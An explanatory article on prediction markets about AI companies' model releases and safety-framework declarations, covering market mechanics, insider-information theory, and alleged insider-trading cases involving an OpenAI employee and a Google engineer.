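# Insider knowledge and company influence in prediction markets on AI developers' safety decisions

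## Markets on AI companies' releases and safety declarations

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events, such as an election result or next month's inflation figure. On several of these exchanges, people bet on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They bet on when Google will release its next model, whether OpenAI will lead a public ranking by a given day, and whether Anthropic will declare that a model needs stronger safeguards. Some employees of these companies know the outcomes early. They are insiders, people who have confidential information about an outcome through a job, a contract or another relationship of trust. The companies also control much of the timing and wording that determine how the bets are settled, so a company can in effect decide which side wins a bet about itself.

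### Event contracts and prices

People trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Each contract has a Yes side and a No side. Under Kalshi's *Market Settlement*, holders of Yes receive $1 per contract if the event happens, and holders of No receive $1 if it does not. A question's resolution is the decision that it has come out Yes, No or void. The resolver is the person, company or voting system that decides this, and the resolution source is the evidence that the contract names as decisive, such as a company's announcement.

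Suppose a Yes contract costs 30 cents, a No contract costs 70, and the correct one pays $1. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects an average profit of 10 cents on each Yes contract, and a trader who thinks it has a 20% chance expects the same profit on each No contract. More generally, if Yes costs *p* dollars and a trader believes the probability is *q*, the expected profit is *q* − *p* on Yes and *p* − *q* on No, so only someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. Buyers of Yes push its price up and buyers of No push it down, so traders read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that either a market is at least as good as the best expert over a long period, or anyone can get rich by betting the expert's opinion against it.

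The percentage a prediction market displays is only an approximate probability. In November 2026, on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a bet on a valuation between $1.5 and $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents for Yes and 37.3 cents for No, so anyone buying both would have paid about $1.06 for a guaranteed $1. Buying No at 37.3 cents was equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between that price and the 68.3 cents it cost to buy Yes. The listed end date was December 2027, and traders have little reason to lock up money for a year to correct an error of two or three cents.

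Larger disagreements can also persist. Kalshi lists contracts on which company's model will top the coding ranking of LiveBench, a set of regularly rewritten test problems, at the end of 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that traders in August were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic, while an eight-member expert panel's median estimate of its chance of winning was 35%. Anyone who trusted the panel could have bought No for around 40 cents, with an expected payout of 65 cents. The panel also saw a 9.5% chance that a company without a Kalshi contract would win, in which case Yes would pay nothing on all nine contracts. On that estimate, the nine Yes prices should have added up to about 90 cents rather than a dollar.

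### Three platforms and their resolvers

Polymarket takes real money and records trades on Polygon, a blockchain, or public ledger maintained by many computers. Traders use wallets, accounts that outsiders see under a nickname or a string of characters, so anyone can follow what a wallet buys without knowing who owns it. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) used these records to classify 12,355 wallets that had made long-shot bets. Polymarket sends customers in the United States to a separate site.

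Polymarket normally leaves the resolution of its markets to UMA, a system in which people stake money on claims about what happened, rather than to its own employees. According to Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond. An objector must post the same amount, which opens a second round of proposals. UMA token holders vote on the outcome only if someone disputes the second proposal as well, and they do so after a day or two of debate. A disputed resolution takes four to six days in total. Polymarket can publish a clarification of the rules during trading, but it may not change the question's fundamental intent.

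Kalshi also takes real money, but it is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It checks its customers' identities, so it knows who its traders are even when the public does not. It also resolves its own contracts. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that the exchange applies the contract's written rules to data from a named source, usually within hours of the close. The exchange's markets team then finalizes the result, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*.

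On Manifold people bet mana (Ṁ), a play currency that they cannot convert to cash, so an insider can win prestige but no money. New users get Ṁ1,000 free. Anyone can write a question, and whoever writes it usually resolves it. Creators may use their own judgment, which permits questions that no exchange with strict rules would list, and moderators overrule them only in exceptional circumstances. Manifold fills trades partly from other users' offers and partly from an automated market maker, a formula that is always ready to buy and sell. The less mana there is behind a question, the further a single bet moves the price. Manifold argues that play-money prices should be taken seriously because users compete for standing, and it publishes its record so that others can check how often events at each stated probability come true.

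### Safety frameworks

Bets on safety mostly refer to a safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties stronger safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities. A capability threshold is the point at which a capability calls for more protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), since superseded, covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic groups its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3, which the company applies at that threshold, includes filters that are hard to trick, controls on who may bypass them, and measures against theft of the model. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release for models with "High" capability. Both companies declare for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic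 describes its policy as voluntary. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What people bet on

Most of these questions concern a release date, a place on a leaderboard or a safeguard declaration. A safeguard declaration is a developer's public statement that a model has reached a capability threshold or will be released under a higher level of safeguards. One example of each follows. The Polymarket figures come from Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, and include those on its page *Will OpenAI have a #1 AI model by June 30?*. The play-money example is Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*.

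| Question | Platform | Volume | Traders | Main resolution source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When will Google release Gemini 3.0 to the public? | Polymarket | $6 million | 3,568 | Official information from Google |
| Will OpenAI have the top model by 30 June 2026? | Polymarket | $377,875 | 1,068 | Chatbot Arena leaderboard |
| Will Anthropic announce an ASL-4 system before the end of 2025? | Manifold | Ṁ286, it appears | 9 | Public statements by Anthropic |

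Volume counts the same dollar each time it changes hands, and mana has no exchange rate with the dollar. Even so, the gap is large, with nearly 400 times as many people trading on the Gemini release as on the ASL-4 question. Total betting on the ASL-4 question came to less than a third of what a new user receives for free. Manifold displayed a 6% chance of an ASL-4 announcement, but with nine traders, that number is closer to a small straw poll than to a busy market's price, and one confident person could have moved it a long way.

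For the Gemini question, a release counted if the public could use the model, even through an open trial with a waiting list, and Google publicly announced that it was available. A closed test did not count. A successor to Gemini 2.0 would count unless Google labelled it Gemini 2.5, so the outcome depended on the name Google chose as well as the release date.

The OpenAI question was a deadline contract, which asks whether an event will happen by a stated date. It would resolve Yes if OpenAI took or tied for first place, however briefly, on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. Polymarket also lists contracts on who will have the best model at the end of a given month. In June 2026 the contract on Anthropic alone had a volume of $1.95 million, according to Struct. According to *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), traders gave Google a 70% chance and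 Anthropic 23% for October, and Meta's chances rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released its Muse Wonder models.

Companies' plans affect model rankings, as does the models' ability. 商傳媒 reported that seven of the eight panellists who assessed the LiveBench contract noted that OpenAI had no Codex-branded coding model in the GPT-5.6 series and that releasing one could change the rankings. Some OpenAI employees presumably knew whether one was coming. Safeguards can also affect rankings. Anthropic had put its leading model, Claude Fable 5, back online in July with new safety filters that also caught some harmless coding requests, and some experts thought its score already reflected the filters.

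### Capability, decision and announcement

A bet that seems to be about how dangerous a model is may depend on what the model can do, what the company decides to do about it, or what the company tells the public. These facts can become true on different dates, so a careful question writer has to specify which one decides the bet.

Two early Manifold questions about ASL-3 had very different resolution rules. In *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies*, traders predicted the quarter in which the first model to reach ASL-3 finished training, regardless of when Anthropic made or reported that determination. The question could resolve only on a clear public disclosure by Anthropic, though, and would become void if the company adopted a policy against such disclosures. The other question was whether any language model released by the end of 2024 would be "dangerously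 ASL-3". Its creator promised to give Anthropic's statements a lot of weight but to overrule them if he or she felt strongly enough. That made it much closer to a bet on capability, but also dependent on one person's opinion.

The ASL-4 question could resolve Yes only if Anthropic or its leaders asserted "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that one of their systems was ASL-4 or higher. Building a model with the relevant abilities, or privately deciding to protect it more heavily, would not have been enough. The question quoted Anthropic's original definition, under which a model could itself have a level. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the term to refer only to sets of safeguards, so a spokesperson using the current vocabulary would have had no reason to say that a system "is ASL-4". Traders have already argued over an ASL-3 question.

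One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its share offering that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

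The capability may have arrived months earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's unpublished data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

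Given these facts, the outcome of a hypothetical contract would have depended on its deadline and wording. A contract on whether Anthropic would announce before November that it had met the threshold would have resolved No, even if METR's suspicion was right. With a deadline at the end of November, the same contract would probably have resolved Yes, unless its terms required a press release. A contract on whether Anthropic would declare that Mythos 5.2 itself had met the threshold would have resolved No, based on the technical report. A contract on whether the research speed-up had occurred by July would have required its resolver to decide a question on which well-informed people still disagreed.

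Prices on release dates are ambiguous in the same way. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. After such a pause, a low price on a release by January could reflect doubts about the model's abilities or the company's choice to hold it back.

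The company has three roles in these markets. Its staff see test results and launch plans first. It decides whether to release a model, delay it or add safeguards. It also often publishes the evidence that the resolver will use. Kalshi has a separate trading ban for each role, covering people with material non-public information, people able to influence the outcome, and employees of the organisation that supplies the deciding data. Some Google employees would have fitted all three descriptions on the Gemini question. On a leaderboard question, an outside organisation publishes the scores, but the company still chooses when to put a new model forward.

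Resolver influence is a company's power to affect how a question about itself is resolved, through what it does, says or publishes. It does not depend on who the formal resolver is. UMA's token holders could vote on the Gemini release, but under the contract they were to look first at Google's own statements. Manifold's staff took over responsibility for resolving the ASL-4 question from an ordinary user, but they too would have had to wait for Anthropic to decide on its wording.

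## How private information gets into a price

Before an AI company releases a model, a growing number of people have information that traders would pay for. Some have seen the model's test scores, and others know the launch date or the wording of the announcement. Not all of these insiders work for the company. How much of their knowledge reaches the price depends on how they trade and on how the people or pricing formula they trade against respond.

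### Who learns about a release, and when

Companies rarely publish their internal calendars, so the table gives a typical order rather than the history of any one model. Outside evaluators can get involved at almost any stage. Under an embargo, journalists agree not to publish before a set time.

| Group | What they tend to learn | Bets it helps with most |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and evaluation staff | How unfinished versions score, including on dangerous tasks | Leaderboards, capability |
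| Safety reviewers and executives | Whether the company will add safeguards, delay or go ahead | Safeguard declarations, distant deadlines |
| Outside evaluators | Part of the same test evidence | Safeguard declarations, capability |
| Launch, legal and communications staff | The model's name, the date and the wording | Near deadlines, questions that turn on wording |
| Early-access customers | That a working version exists and how good it is | Releases, leaderboards |
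| Journalists under embargo | The text and exact time of the announcement | Contracts about to expire |

Few of these people know the whole answer. An evaluator may know that a model is dangerous but not when it will be released, and a press officer may know the date but not the test results. Plans also change. An employee who knew in mid-November that an Anthropic model was ready could still have lost a bet on its general release in December, because Amodei announced the pause on 30 November.

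Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators often tested a model's final checkpoint, or saved version, shortly before the public release. Anyone who received that checkpoint could guess that a launch was near. In June, METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

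Evaluators now see more of AI developers' unreleased work, and earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A trader betting on which company will have the best model could gain more from seeing four competitors' unreleased work than from anything one company's staff know.

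In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and named two further evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR team members use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, covering four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A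 Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's team will have six weeks with a handful of models from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. At least one model is for internal use only, and the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about it.

An evaluator's staff may still know more than the public after its report is published. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic filed its declaration about the research threshold five days later. In between, anyone who had seen the unredacted evidence was better placed than the public to bet on such a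 declaration, though they might not have known whether Anthropic intended to make one.

Evaluators have rules on conflicts of interest. Anthropic wants them to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes staff with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. But a person who owns no shares in a company can still profit from knowing its launch date.

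Customers and journalists are the last groups to learn private information before the public does. In September, OpenAI gave its new model to a limited number of organisations before most paying subscribers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also mentions a press briefing around the launch. A contract that counts only general public availability can stay open after a limited release like this, and the organisations with early access may hear about the wider release before other traders do.

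### Trading against a formula

The effect of an inside trade is easiest to calculate when the insider trades against an automated market maker. For this kind of market maker, economists often use the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson devised. A scoring rule rewards forecasters according to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), Hanson turned such a rule into a market that many people can use in succession. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's, a payoff that *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states formally.

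In practice traders just buy shares. Let *s* be the number of Yes shares that the market maker has sold, minus those it has bought back. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the cost function for a single Yes/No question, which in this notation is

*C*(*s*) = *b* · ln(1 + e^((*s* + *a*)/*b*)).

A trader pays the difference between *C* after the purchase and *C* before it. The constant *a* sets the opening price, and *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. The price *p* of the next tiny fraction of a share is the slope of *C*. Working out that slope and solving for *s* gives *s* + *a* = *b* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is called the logit of *p*. Substituting this back gives *C* = −*b* · ln(1 − *p*). A trader who buys Yes until the price has risen from *p*₀ to *p*₁ therefore

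- pays *b* · ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)),
- receives *b* · (logit *p*₁ − logit *p*₀) shares, and
- makes a net profit of *b* · ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if Yes wins.

In an invented market on whether a company will announce stronger safeguards by Friday, *b* is 1,000 and the price of Yes is 10%. An employee who has seen the draft announcement buys Yes until the price reaches 60%, paying about 811 for about 2,603 shares, or an average of 0.31 each. The employee makes a profit of about 1,792 if the announcement appears by Friday, but loses the 811 if the company drops it.

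Under this rule, traders maximise their expected profit by moving the price to the probability they believe is right. An employee who puts the chance at 60% should stop at 60%, with an expected profit of 0.6 × 1,792 − 0.4 × 811, or about 751. Someone who is certain should keep buying, but the return falls quickly. Moving the price from 60% to 99% costs another 3,689 and adds only 501 to the profit. An insider who has little money or wants to avoid attention would probably stop well before 99%. A price of 60% could therefore come from a confident insider with a small budget or an unsure one with a large budget.

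However well informed the traders are, the market maker can lose at most *b* · ln 10 if the price starts at 10% and Yes wins, or about 2,303 when *b* = 1,000. Whoever funds the market maker is in effect offering that sum for the information. With *b* = 100, the employee could make the same move from 10% to 60% for 81 and would earn only 179. In a small market, then, one insider can greatly improve the forecast for a small reward, and one mistaken trader can spoil it at little cost. Manifold uses a different formula, but its thin markets have the same weakness.

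### Order books and adverse selection

Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, in which traders post offers at prices they choose and other traders accept them. Traders who suspect that someone knows more than they do can withdraw or change their offers, so an insider has to consider how they will react.

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how private information gets into a price, using three kinds of traders. One insider knows what an asset will be worth, noise traders buy and sell at random, and market makers compete to take the other side. In each round, the market makers see only the combined orders of the insider and the noise traders, and they set the price at the asset's expected value given that total. Heavy buying may come from the insider or from chance, so they raise the price less than they would if they knew it all came from the insider.

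Suppose Yes costs 20 cents, the insider knows that it will pay $1, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by a cent. Everyone in a round trades at the same final price. If the insider buys 4,000 shares, the price will on average be 60 cents and the profit $1,600. With 6,000 shares, the price will on average be 80 cents and the profit $1,200. More generally, if the price starts at *p*₀, the asset is worth *v* and each share raises the price by λ, the expected profit on *x* shares is (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*) · *x*. This profit is largest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ, which on average moves the price halfway to the true value.

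In Kyle's single-round model, the price reflects only half of the insider's private information. With many rounds, the insider spreads out purchases because a large early order would make later ones more expensive. If trading is continuous, the information enters the price at a constant rate and is fully reflected only when trading ends.

Noise traders help hide the insider's trades. Kyle found that if they trade twice as much, the insider can also trade twice as much and earn twice the profit, without any change in how prices behave. By that reasoning, the busy Gemini contract would have hidden an insider far better than the ASL-4 question, which had only a handful of traders.

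Prediction markets on an AI company differ from Kyle's model in important ways. Kyle's asset can take any value, whereas an event contract pays either zero or a dollar, so his result that exactly half of the insider's information reaches the price would not carry over. Kyle also assumes a single insider. If several colleagues know the same launch date, each has a reason to buy before the others do, and the price should move faster. Insiders may also not know when the news will become public. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* (2007) models an insider who keeps receiving news about an asset's value until a public announcement at a random time. The insider trades so that the information enters the price gradually until a certain point, then trades large amounts, so that the price reflects each new development at once.

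Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, looked at the same problem from the market maker's side. Their dealer sells at an ask price and buys at a lower bid price, and the gap between the two is the spread. They showed that the presence of better-informed traders is enough to produce a spread, even if the dealer does not mind risk and makes no profit on average.

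A version in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) fits event contracts well, because the asset is worth either 0 or 1. Each arriving trader is informed with probability ρ. An informed trader buys only if the answer is Yes, so every purchase is some evidence for Yes. If Yes and No start out equally likely and uninformed traders buy or sell at random, then by Bayes' rule the dealer breaks even with an ask of (1 + ρ)/2 and a bid of (1 − ρ)/2. When 10% of traders are informed, the ask is 55 cents and the bid is 45 cents. When 40% are informed, the ask is 70 cents and the bid is 30 cents.

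At an ask of 55 cents, the dealer loses 45 cents to each buyer who turns out right and gains 55 cents from each who turns out wrong. Since 55% of buyers turn out right, the dealer breaks even on average. But an uninformed buyer pays 55 cents for a contract worth 50 on the public evidence. This is adverse selection, the loss that ordinary traders and market makers suffer because the people most eager to trade with them know more. Here the dealer passes all of this loss on to ordinary traders.

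A larger share of insiders widens the spread at first, but the spread then narrows faster. Each purchase multiplies the odds of Yes by (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of informed traders. With 10% informed traders, it takes fifteen more purchases than sales to bring the price above 95 cents, but with 40% it takes only four. After those four purchases, the spread has fallen from 40 cents to about 6, because the dealer has learned most of what the insiders know.

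But a market maker may not last that long, because the calculation assumes that ordinary traders accept any spread. If they refuse to overpay by 20 cents, insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, and the market maker has to widen the spread again. There may be no spread at which the market maker breaks even, which is why *Asymmetric Information and Bid-Ask Spreads in the Eurocurrency Markets* restricts the result to cases where an equilibrium exists. On an AI contract, a market maker who suspects that employees are trading might post smaller offers, widen the spread before an expected launch, or leave. A market with a bid of 30 cents and an ask of 70 gives readers little idea of the probability.

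### Why deadlines suit insiders

Outsiders can often tell that a company will soon release a new model, but they rarely know the day. Launch staff may already know it, and a deadline contract lets them bet using that knowledge.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) separates knowledge of whether an event will happen from knowledge of when. It uses deadline ladders, which are sets of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents, one for 31 March cost 63 cents, and one for 31 December cost 75 cents. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year and, if one came, about a 27% chance that it would come by the end of February (0.20/0.75). A trader who knew only that there would be a strike that year could buy a contract that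 paid a dollar for 75 cents, while one who knew the date could get the same dollar for 20 cents.

The paper divides each trader's profit in the same way. Let *p* be the price of the contract, π the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and *G* = *p*/π. If both contracts resolve Yes, a Yes share earns *G*(1 − π) from the event happening and 1 − *G* from its timing. For the February contract, about 7 cents of the 80-cent profit came from the strike happening at all and 73 cents from its timing. An employee who knew the date of a model release would have the same advantage if the contracts on it had the same prices.

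Knowledge of a delay can be just as valuable. The contract on a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents in the middle of that month, when No cost about 22 cents, and then resolved No. A manager who has just postponed a launch could likewise buy No on a contract that the launch will happen by the original date.

Across 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, Fan and colleagues found that the median price one day before the first news report was 10 cents for contracts that expired within a day after the event and 78 cents for those that expired at least 90 days after it. On the same measure, prices correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison group, whose dates were public, but only 56% of the geopolitical events. An AI developer's staff may know the date of a model launch in advance, as everyone does with a central-bank meeting, while the public has to guess it, as with a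 geopolitical event.

The researchers also compared each ladder with a simple forecast that had the same overall probability but assumed an equal chance on every day. Only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, and this estimate is uncertain enough that prices may have predicted dates no better than the simple forecast. The markets studied covered geopolitical events. Prices might predict the dates of model releases better, because companies sometimes hint at a launch in advance.

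Traders' gains and losses from these poorly predicted dates came to $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether the event would happen. One per cent of the accounts that profited from timing took 80% of that profit. Yet adding recent purchases by the most successful accounts to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within three days. The accounts with the clearest record of timing profits posted offers, rather than accepting other people's, for 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for other accounts, which fits professional market making at least as well as inside knowledge.

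Even so, known cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket systematically involve deadline contracts, according to *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026), which reviewed the public record, including bets on OpenAI product launches. Someone who knows the date would naturally buy cheap Yes shares shortly before the event, but that strategy is also the easiest to notice. An employee who quietly buys No before a delay profits when nothing happens, which probably attracts much less attention.

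## Suspected insider trading on OpenAI and Google markets

OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with doing the same. Analysts and journalists suspect that insiders placed dozens of other bets on the two companies, mostly on launch dates, but their evidence consists almost entirely of trading records.

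### The employee OpenAI dismissed

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on Polymarket and other prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had written in an internal message about the dismissal earlier in the year that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". WIRED described this as the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over prediction-market trades.

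OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so the public does not know which contracts were involved, what they cost, how much the employee staked or won, or how long before the news the trades took place. Simo's wording could cover someone who passed information to a friend as well as someone who placed bets. It also does not specify whether the information concerned a product launch, a business deal or a safety test.

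This is still the best-established case, because an employer, unlike outside analysts, can compare an employee's bets with the information the employee had access to. But OpenAI published none of its evidence, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion or rule out that the employee disputed what counted as confidential. They also cannot tell whether any of the accounts that analysts have flagged belonged to this person.

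US prosecutors do not seem to have taken up the case by the spring. The Google engineer they charged in May was the second person that year to face US criminal charges of insider trading on a prediction market, after a soldier.

### The Google engineer and Year in Search

Every December Google publishes Year in Search, which lists the year's top trending searches. The case matters because it offers an unusually detailed account of how someone at an AI developer may have used internal data to place bets, although the rankings have nothing to do with AI safety.

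Polymarket opened contracts on the 2025 lists in October of that year. On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced a criminal complaint against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued him the same day. No court has found that he did what the two complaints allege.

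The complaint accuses Spagnuolo of trading on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that he allegedly opened the confidential data on 15 October 2025, using an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. The account placed its first bets on the lists the next day. He allegedly looked at the data again on 27 November, a week before Google announced the results on 4 December.

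The internal data changed between those two dates. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), he allegedly first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would be the most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd after d4vd overtook Lamar. So even someone with Google's own figures would have picked the wrong winner in October.

Prosecutors say the account bet a total of $2,754,092 on about 25 outcomes and made a profit of about $1.2 million. Most of the money was bet on "No". *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the complaint's figures for four of the bets. The table gives these figures, along with the profit each bet would have made at its average price.

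| Contract on which the account bought No | Stake | Average price of No | Profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori is the most-searched person | $937,688 | 85 cents | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV is the most-searched person | $613,587 | 56 cents | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump is the most-searched person | $509,149 | 90 cents | about $57,000 |
| Donald Trump is in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | about $88,000 |

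These four bets account for 81% of the stake and about two thirds of the alleged profit. The complaint says the account bet on outcomes "that the market treated as unlikely", but that description does not fit these four, since a No contract at 90 cents is a bet on the favourite. The bet against the Pope earned the most because the market gave him a 44% chance, its largest error among the four.

Betting on No also suited someone whose information might change. Lamar led in October and d4vd led in November, but a bet against the Pope would win whichever of them finished first.

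A gambler who had no inside information and simply distrusted the favourites would have had a fair chance of winning all three of the largest bets. Only one person can be first, so if the average prices were right, the chance that it would be none of Censori, the Pope and Trump was 100 − 15 − 44 − 10, or 31%. This figure is rough because the account bought at different times.

The whole record is harder to attribute to luck. In an announcement reproduced by Mondo Visione, the regulator alleges "near-perfect accuracy" on at least 23 contracts. But many of those contracts overlapped, so a trader who was right about the top of one list would have won several bets at once. The strongest part of the prosecution's case is probably the allegation that the trader opened the data and then bet, which does not depend on how improbable the wins were.

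#### The bet on d4vd

Most news coverage focused on the bet on d4vd, whom traders had given almost no chance. Accounts of this bet differ widely. Scannell (2026), in *Federal Prosecutors Charge Google Engineer For Allegedly Using Insider Info*, cites two stakes from the complaint: $381.12 on d4vd appearing among the most-searched people, and $5 on him coming first, at a price barely above zero. BeInCrypto had reported in December that the account turned $10,647 into nearly $200,000.

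That return implies an average price of a little over 5 cents. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* also gives a price of roughly 5 cents, although both sources put d4vd's chance in the market at 0.2%. Perhaps the complaint's figures cover only the first purchases, and later ones pushed the price up. If the smaller figures are complete, the most famous bet in the case contributed very little to the profit.

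The alleged insider trading did not lead the market to the right answer. The Defiant described this as a rare occasion on which Polymarket and many of its best-regarded traders were "utterly wrong". Someone certain that d4vd would win could have made far more than the trader did by buying heavily at under a cent. Few shares may have been on offer at that price, or the trader may have worried about attracting attention or about the data changing again.

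#### Tracing the account

Google mistakenly published its results page five or six hours before the official announcement, then took it down. Anyone who noticed could have placed winning bets that day without knowing anybody at Google. Press reports in December made this explanation seem more plausible than it does now, because they described a deposit of about $3 million and a profit made within a day. The complaint describes bets spread over seven weeks, and the early publication could not explain most of them.

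Investigators say they connected the account to Spagnuolo through a cryptocurrency wallet. According to Edelstein, about $149,980 went from this wallet in November, through a currency-swapping service, to a payment account opened in Spagnuolo's name with his Italian identity card. After the contracts resolved, roughly $5 million moved from the Polymarket account to the same wallet, then through further swaps and a service that offers added privacy. The name AlphaRaccoon disappeared from the account when people online began to speculate that it belonged to a Google insider. The payment records are stronger evidence than the name change, because an innocent trader might also want to drop a name that had attracted accusations.

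The FBI accused Spagnuolo of abusing "elevated access", but Google said in a statement carried by Insurance Journal (2026) that he had used "a tool available to all employees" to reach its marketing material. The company called the betting a serious breach of its policies and said it had placed him on leave. If Google is right about the tool, any of its employees could have been an insider on these contracts, whereas a launch date may be known only to the people working on the launch.

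Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges on 2 September 2026, arguing that the bets were foreign gambling outside the reach of US law and that the data had no commercial value to Google. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes WIRED's report that Spagnuolo was not outright denying having made money from internal information. There appears to have been no ruling on the motion by early December.

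### Suspicions about Gemini launch dates

AlphaRaccoon may also have bet on the launch of Google's Gemini 3.0. In December 2025 several outlets reported that the account had earlier won more than $150,000 on it. The claim seems to come mainly from Haeju Jeong, a Meta engineer who drew attention to the account on social media and whom Card Player quotes. The Defiant cites a lower figure, "$100K+".

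The reports also differ on which model the account bet on. Gizmodo says the account picked the exact launch day of Gemini 3.0 in November, while BeInCrypto says it picked the release date of Gemini 3.0 Flash, a separate model. BeInCrypto's version is very unlikely. On 28 November people were still betting on when Flash would come out, and gave it only a 9% chance of appearing by mid-December. If the account did make this money in November, it almost certainly did so on the main Gemini 3.0 release.

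None of these reports says how much the account bet, what price it paid or how long before the launch it bought, although Gizmodo notes that the odds were much less lopsided than on some of the search bets. An outsider could also have won, since thousands of people traded on the Gemini 3.0 release and some of them were bound to pick the right date. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention Gemini, and the charges are based on the Year in Search bets, so a conviction would not establish that Spagnuolo had traded on confidential information about an AI model.

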